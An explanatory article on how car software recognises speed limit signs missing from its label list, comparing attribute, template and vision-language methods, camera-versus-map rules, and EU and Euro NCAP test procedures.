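Rejection keeps the car from showing a wrong limit, but the driver still doesn't get the right one. To report 150, the software has to put the answer together from parts it already recognises.

*A Unified Framework for Coarse-to-Fine Recognition of Traffic Signs* (Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, 2015) describes a system with 19 attribute detectors: four for colours, three for shapes and 12 for content, such as "two-digit number" or "pointing right". A Bayesian network, which models how likely the attributes are to occur together, corrects improbable combinations. The attributes then determine a broad category, such as speed limits, and a smaller classifier picks the exact sign within it. If the attributes fit no category, the system rejects the image. In the paper's illustration, seven attributes are enough to identify 11 signs without any training images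 of them.

This solves only part of the problem on the D3. The system could recognise a speed limit sign from its red rim, round shape and three-digit number, but the smaller classifier would still have no label for 150. A digit reader could read the number, because the digits 1, 5 and 0 all appear on familiar signs. With ten labels, one for each digit, it can read any limit.

This freedom also allows more errors. If a digit reader gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, it reads a three-digit number correctly only 97% of the time. It might read 120 as 180, an error that a classifier without a 180 label can't make. It would also correctly read a "100" sticker on the back of a bus. It therefore works best as the second reading in the procedure above, as a check on the classifier's number. If the classifier has no label for 150, that number has to come from the digit reader, and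 another check, such as a template, has to confirm it.

Attribute methods have had limited success with whole signs that were absent from training. In *A novel traffic sign recognition approach for open scenarios*, Cao, Wu and colleagues report beating random guessing, a very low standard for a car, by at least 29.96% on Chinese signs and 24.25% on German ones.

### Matching the sign to a picture or a description

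Another approach compares the camera image with official pictures of signs, so a developer can add a sign by adding its picture. In Shneier's *Road Sign Detection and Recognition* (2005), software finds signs by their colour, shape and position in the image, then matches them to templates. *Research on traffic sign small target recognition algorithm* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a modern detector to find the sign and its broad type, then compares it with standard pictures. The paper reports much higher accuracy than with the detector alone.

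Templates can also replace photographs in training. *Generative One-Shot Learning (GOL)* (2018) starts with one template per sign and alters it to create artificial training images. The resulting classifier still has a fixed list of labels, but the manufacturer can train it on a new sign before its test cars have photographed one.

*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies signs by matching descriptions instead of pictures. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes the sign in the camera image. The software then finds the five most similar descriptions in a database of 303 regulatory signs from Ohio, and a language model picks the best match. None of these models was trained specifically on road signs.

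The system identified 95.58% of the official pictures and 82.45% of 181 signs photographed on Ohio roads. The correct sign was among the five candidates for 96.45% of the road photographs, so most errors on them came from choosing the wrong candidate. Two general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below 10% when asked to identify the official pictures directly. Signs outside the database were usually further from all the stored descriptions, so a distance threshold could reject many of them, although Zhu and colleagues give no error rate for this.

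This system's descriptions replace the actual speed limit with a phrase such as "two-digit number", so it can recognise a speed limit sign, but other software has to read the number. It also took 3.99 seconds on average and never less than 2.48, while the EU rules allow only two seconds after the car passes the sign. It is better suited to checking stored images.

Vision-language models can also name a sign without a database, but models not trained on signs have done poorly in published tests. Zhao and colleagues tested three such models on their worldwide collection. The models were 7% to 14% accurate when given only the names of the signs and 10% to 18% accurate when also given descriptions of the rules and typical surroundings. After training on signs, they reached about 95%. All three are several years old, so current models would probably do much better without training on signs. *SignReasoner*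 (2026) tested newer models on describing complex signs, such as those with several directions or lanes, and the best one reached 68.0%.

The recent error rates vary enormously because the tests differ in what was unfamiliar:

| Test | What was unfamiliar | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, CLIP trained on signs | The region or dataset used for testing | 6.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, road photographs | All the signs, but each had a description in the database | 17.6% |
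| *SignReasoner*, best untrained model | Complex signs to describe | 32.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues, video | Signs outside the label list or in an unusual form | 63.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, best untrained model | All the signs | 82.5% |

The 6.5% shows that a model can recognise familiar kinds of sign in a region where it has no training images, but not that it can recognise a sign with a new meaning, because all the labels were on its list. None of these tests isolates the problem on the D3, which is a new number on a familiar design. Reading a new number should be easier than most of these tests if the software reads the digits separately.

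### Camera, map or the lower limit

Even when both sources have a clear answer, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. In the introduction to its ISA regulation, the European Commission writes that real numerical speed limit signs "should always take precedence" over other information in the vehicle. The introduction explains the law but isn't binding. The binding part does require cars to recognise these signs under normal conditions.

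The principle gives precedence to the actual sign, not to the camera's reading of it. A list therefore respects the principle when it removes a false reading of 85 from a taped 35 sign, but not when it removes a correct reading of 150 from a real sign on the D3. According to the same introduction, signs may be vandalised, manipulated or badly placed, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit.

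Stolařová, Valeo's head of sign-reading development, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides whether the system should give more weight to the map or the camera.

The best argument for trusting the camera is that only the camera can detect a speed limit that changed this morning. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) gives roadworks as the main example of such a change, and says the map is useful when another vehicle hides the sign. The camera system in that paper missed about 10% of signs and misread about 1%. At these rates, the map is more often useful for supplying limits from signs the camera missed than for overruling the camera.

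Bargeton and colleagues use a rule of this kind. Their software switches to the map's limit only when the last confirmed sign is too old and no nearby road has a different limit that could cause confusion.

The case for trusting the map is strongest when the camera reads a number that isn't on a road sign. Early systems often mistook speed stickers on lorries and buses for road signs. When Stolařová took the Auto.cz journalists on a test drive in a built-up part of Prague, the car passed a bus at a stop and read 100 from a sticker. The error didn't happen again on a second drive, but one drive is weak evidence that she had fixed it. A map with the correct urban limit or a list of valid urban labels would have prevented the error.

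A cautious manufacturer might always choose the lower limit. If at least one source is right, the car never shows a limit that is too high. But it adopts every limit that is too low, whether from an old map or a sign on a side road. Drivers who get many needless warnings may switch the system off. An attacker who wants to slow traffic would need to fool only one source.

The greatest danger is sudden braking. Suppose a car on a motorway at 130 km/h misreads a sign as 20, and another car is following one second, or 36 metres, behind. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind doesn't react, they collide after three seconds. Braking at 3 m/s² extends this to 4.9 seconds, and braking at 1 m/s² to 8.5 seconds. The regulation doesn't require hard braking. When cruise control is on, the car may respond to a lower limit by reducing engine power, or it may just warn the driver.

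The best default is to let a clear numerical sign overrule the map if the sign's label is on the valid list, and to use the four-outcome procedure if it isn't. The car's response should then depend on which mistake would be worse. An unconfirmed higher limit shouldn't make the car accelerate, and an unconfirmed lower limit should make it slow gently while it gathers more evidence. On the D3, a car that follows this policy might keep showing 130 with a question mark. The driver could still press the accelerator to reach 150, so this would be a much smaller error than slowing to 50.

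### Correcting the rules from logged conflicts

Each conflict is also a possible report of a mistake in the list. Besides the camera's original label and the location, the car should store the valid mass, the version of the map and the rule that excluded the label. The manufacturer can then look for patterns across many cars:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars read the same excluded label at many places | A new sign or a change in the law | Check official sources and add the label |
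| Many cars read it at only one place | A local exception, tampering or a sign for another road | Have a person inspect the images |
| One car has conflicts at many places | A faulty camera, wrong position or old data | Check that car |
| Conflicts are scattered across cars and places | Ordinary misreadings | Keep the rule |

Agreement between many cars is strong evidence that something persistent is there, but not that it is a genuine sign, because a hundred cars with the same classifier can misread the same piece of tape. A slower system of a different design, such as the one Zhu and colleagues built, could check the stored images before a person makes the final decision, since a delay of four seconds wouldn't matter.

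The manufacturer shouldn't let software change the rules automatically. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) describes a system that reports a change when it detects a sign and the stored map has no sign of the same type nearby. The system was 85% accurate overall, which is useful for choosing places to inspect but too low for editing a hard constraint.

In one test on a campus, the system correctly detected that four signs were gone and six were still there. It never detected a roadworks sign that was also missing from the stored map. It therefore correctly reported no change, but the map remained incomplete, because a log of conflicts doesn't include signs that both the camera and the map miss.

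Checking labels against the list of valid signs can also miss errors caused by a change in a sign's design. Stolařová told Auto.cz that Sweden had slightly redesigned the running children on its warning sign, and that Volvo's camera then read it as a roadworks sign. The developers had to add the new design to their database. Warnings for children and roadworks are both valid on most roads, so the wrong label wouldn't have conflicted with the list. To find errors like this, a manufacturer also needs complaints from drivers and regular checks of readings that caused no conflict.

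## Testing whether the constraint helps

Ledaguenel and colleagues proved that a mask never turns a right answer into a wrong one while the true label is on the valid list. If a developer tests a mask only on listed signs, with the right context, the mask will therefore look useful, or at worst harmless, even if it fails on every new sign. To find the harm, the developer also has to test signs that the list leaves out and cases where the car has the wrong context.

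### Four sets of signs

A fair test uses one classifier and four sets of images: ordinary signs, tampered signs, signs whose true label is not on the list, and signs paired with a wrong context. The classifier needs to process each image only once, because the developer can store all its probabilities and use them to work out the label with and without the constraint. The developer can also use them to test a soft constraint or the four-outcome procedure.

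Using the same images for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a mask raises accuracy on 10,000 signs from 98% to 98.45%. If each version had its own 10,000 signs, the gain of 0.45 percentage points would have a standard error of about 0.19 points because of chance differences between the samples. On the same signs, only the 45 labels that changed from wrong to right affect the comparison, and the standard error is √45 / 10,000, or about 0.07 points.

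*Ordinary signs* should come from drives that were not used to write the rules. People should determine the true labels from the images, because if the labels came from a map that is also part of the context, the map's mistakes would be counted as correct. The developer should report how many errors the mask corrects, how many it replaces with different errors, and the constraint coverage.

For *tampered signs*, the developer should test two kinds of attack, one that ignores the list of valid labels and an adaptive one that aims for a wrong label on the list. Besides accuracy, the developer should report how often the attacker gets the intended label and how far the wrong speed limit is from the true one.

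*Signs off the list* are rare on the road, but a developer can imitate them by deleting a label, such as 120 from the German motorway list, and testing images of that sign. With the mask on, the classifier gets all of these wrong, so accuracy is not very informative. It is more useful to report how many correct readings the mask suppresses and whether the car then rejects the sign, shows a lower limit or shows a higher one. Signs for which the classifier has no label belong in a separate row, since the mask can't suppress a correct reading that the classifier could never make.

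To measure how often the real list omits a sign, someone has to check every sign in a random sample of places against the list. Deleting labels doesn't measure this. If none of *n* signs is missing from the list, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need roughly 2,700 signs with no omission to be fairly sure that the rate is below 0.11%, the break-even point for a classifier with 99.5% accuracy. Ten identical signs on one motorway should count as one sign towards that total.

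The developer can make *signs with a wrong context* by changing the context of ordinary images. The changes should match mistakes that cars really make, such as keeping the previous country after a border, placing the car on the parallel road or using a two-year-old map, because random contexts would exaggerate the harm. The developer should also report how often a low valid mass signaled a problem.

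Here is what the results for a mask might look like. All the numbers are invented:

| Set | Signs | Correct without the mask | Correct with the mask | Errors corrected | Correct readings suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,845 | 45 | 0 |
| Tampered, attacker ignores the list | 250 | 75 | 165 | 90 | 0 |
| Tampered, attacker aims for a valid label | 250 | 75 | 77 | 2 | 0 |
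| True label off the list | 200 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Wrong context | 1,000 | 980 | 912 | 3 | 71 |

Total accuracy across the rows is misleading because it depends on how many off-list signs the developer chose to include. The mask lowers it from 95.0% to 94.0% in this test, but with fewer off-list signs the same mask would appear to help.

Weighting the rows by how common each case is on the road gives a meaningful average, but it hides the failure on off-list signs. Suppose that 100,000 signs include 100 that are off the list, 500 that the car reads with the wrong context and 10 that someone has tampered with. With the mask, the classifier gets about 447 more ordinary signs and two more tampered signs right, but 90 fewer off-list signs and 34 fewer signs with the wrong context. Overall accuracy rises from 97.99% to 98.31%, so a developer who sees only that figure would approve the mask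 without learning that the car now misreads every off-list sign.

### The EU's approval drive

The European Commission's rules for approving ISA require a 400 km drive on public roads. The manufacturer, the approval authority and the technical service that runs the test agree on the route beforehand. It must start and end at the same point, with at least 15% of the distance driven in darkness. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (counted together with expressways and dual carriageways) must each make up at least 25% of the distance. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has stayed within 5% either way over the last 50 km.

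The score is the *true positive distance*:

$$TP_D = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

To pass, a car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance overall and at least 80% on each type of road, so it can have the wrong limit for up to 40 of the 400 km.

Of the four sets, the drive mostly tests ordinary signs. The rules require reliable readings only of signs that aren't significantly damaged or covered, which leaves out most tampering. The total distance, *d*<sub>total</sub>, includes only stretches where the national limit applies or where a sign from the Commission's catalogue sets the limit. The catalogue has no 150 km/h sign, so on a literal reading the 150 km/h stretch of the Czech D3 wouldn't count while its signs show 150, and misreading them wouldn't affect a car's result.

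The test with unmapped signs, which the testers may not combine with the long drive, comes closer to testing signs that aren't on the car's list. But a car can pass it without encountering any such sign. The manufacturer may also have the country set correctly before the test, so the test wouldn't show what happens when a driver forgets to change the country setting.

### Scoring each change of limit

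A distance score gives little weight to the moments when a sign matters most. Suppose the speed limit changes 20 times on a 100 km route, and the car shows the wrong limit for 0.4 km after each change. The car is wrong for only 8 km, so it scores 92% by distance and passes, even though it got every change wrong. At 50 km/h, each error would last 29 seconds.

Thatcham Research scored cars both ways in a study it published in June 2026. According to Auto Express, its team drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 about 4,500 miles in total over more than three weeks. Each time the speed limit changed, they recorded whether the car displayed the new limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that they ignored delays of up to two seconds and counted changes the car missed altogether as errors.

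The two scores are related. If a route has *n* changes per kilometre, the car gets a share *E* of them right, and each error lasts for an average distance *ℓ*, then

$$\text{accuracy by distance} = 1 - n\,(1-E)\,\ell$$

The average distance between changes is 1/*n*, so *nℓ* is the length of a typical error as a share of that distance. The last column of this table gives *nℓ* for each car, on the assumption that every error began at a change of limit:

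| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Length of an error relative to the gap between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 17% |

The MG made the most errors and took the longest to recover from them, relative to how often the limit changed. All three cars would pass if the minimum were 90% by distance. Yousif Al-Ani, the Thatcham engineer, told Auto Express that it should probably be 90% by event, which only the BMW reached.

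Event scoring would also make the effect of a constraint easier to see. If a valid list prevented a tenth of the MG's errors, its event score would rise by 2.6 points and its distance score by only 0.9.

All three cars in the study displayed some of the impossible limits that Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out, which hints at how much a list might help. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports only "multiple instances" of these errors. An exact count would allow the filter's constraint coverage to be calculated.

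Al-Ani said that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW was much further off. A limit that is off by 10 mph is often legal on the same road, so a list of legal limits would probably miss many of the Tesla's errors. It might catch a larger share of the BMW's errors, although the BMW made fewer.

### Euro NCAP's 2,000-kilometre drive

Euro NCAP, the independent organisation that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, has scored both distance and events since 2026. Its earlier road check covered only about 100 km and didn't distinguish much between systems. Autocar notes that Euro NCAP had rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5, but Thatcham found a 16-point gap between the MG and the i5 by event.

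Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires the new drive to cover at least 2,000 km across three to five countries, with at least 20% of the distance in each. At least 10% of the drive takes place at night. In each country, highways make up at least 60% of the route, roads between towns 20% to 30%, and urban roads 5% to 10%. The large share of highway driving raises the distance score, since a car can cover many kilometres of highway without a change of limit.

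Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* explains that the testers fit the car with laser scanners, radar and cameras to find the true limit. One camera films the instrument cluster and another films the road, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, and a positioning system locates the car to within 2 cm. The testers choose the countries at random from nine, so a manufacturer can't tune its system for just one or two of them. That should also make it harder to do well with a list that is accurate in only a few countries.

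Euro NCAP counts more kinds of event than Thatcham did. An event occurs when the legal limit changes, when the displayed limit changes, or when the car correctly ignores the first instance of a sign that applies only in snow or to other vehicles. A change on the display is valid only if it comes within two seconds before or after the legal change. (Below 20 km/h, it can also be within 10 metres.)

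The second kind of event matters for testing a constraint. If a car in a 50 zone reads 100 from a sticker on a bus, the displayed limit changes but the legal limit doesn't. A test that counts only changes in the legal limit could miss this error, but Euro NCAP counts it, so a valid list that removed the 100 would improve the score. However, the event score covers only the types of speed limit that the manufacturer claims the system can handle, while the distance score covers all types.

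A car gets two points for scoring more than 80% by distance and two for its event score. The protocol gives the event threshold as "> 80 -10%", which probably means that 70% is enough. These are four of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. A manufacturer can earn another two by streaming speed limit data to the car continuously, or one by updating it over the air at least every three months. Both are more frequent than the yearly map updates that the EU requires.

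What Car? reports that a car needs at least 80% accuracy in speed limit recognition, subject to a 10% tolerance, to get five stars. However, Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to the AION UT, a Chinese electric hatchback, even though it lost points because its speed limit recognition was only 68% accurate.

The first two results in the next table come from Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). The third comes from *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article on the German site ecomento.de.

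| Car | Countries | Correct by event | Correct by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | Italy, France, Germany, Austria | 86% | 97% |
| ZEEKR 7GT | Spain, France | 79% | 89% |
| BMW X5 | Spain, Italy, France | 91% | 97% |

The two BMWs have the same score by distance but differ by five points by event. Some of this difference may come from their different routes. The ZEEKR's drive covered only two countries, although the protocol requires at least three. Its 89% is just below the EU's pass mark, but the approval drive has such a different mix of roads that the car could still pass it.

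### Separating the constraint from the rest of the car

All these tests measure the whole system, without switching any constraint off. If one car does better than another, the reason could be its camera, its map, its list of valid labels or the software that decides which road a sign applies to. The published scores don't show whether a car has such a list.

A score for the whole car can be a misleading measure of how well it reads signs, as a Belgian test of Tesla's driver-supervised self-driving system shows. The road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km over three days in July 2026. *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the car's screen showed it had recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed 50 as the limit. *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* (The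 Brussels Times) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the stretches tested in 30 zones, averaging 44 km/h when it did. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and its test was small, but the mismatch on the screen is easy to check on video.

A test of the classifier would count these readings of 30 as correct, but a road test counts the displayed 50 as wrong. A list of valid labels wouldn't have helped, because the sign reading was already right and 50 is a common urban limit. To locate such errors, the manufacturer should record the label before the constraint, the label after it and the displayed limit at every sign.

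The manufacturer can then replay the recorded drive through the car's complete software, once with the constraint and once without. Correcting the final labels afterwards isn't enough, because the software votes across frames and stores earlier limits, so one changed label can affect the display for several kilometres. Scoring both replays by Euro NCAP's rules for events would show how much the constraint changes what the driver sees. It wouldn't show how the driver or the cruise control would have reacted, because the car's speed is fixed in the recording.

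Even a 2,000 km replay could miss a serious wrongful exclusion. If the route included all 47 km of the D3 stretch while the signs showed 150, a car that got the whole stretch wrong would lose at most 2.4 percentage points when scored by distance. Scored by event, it might get only a few wrong out of thousands, because the ten signs in each direction mostly repeat the same limit. The manufacturer should therefore add recordings from roads where signs have recently changed, and report those results separately.
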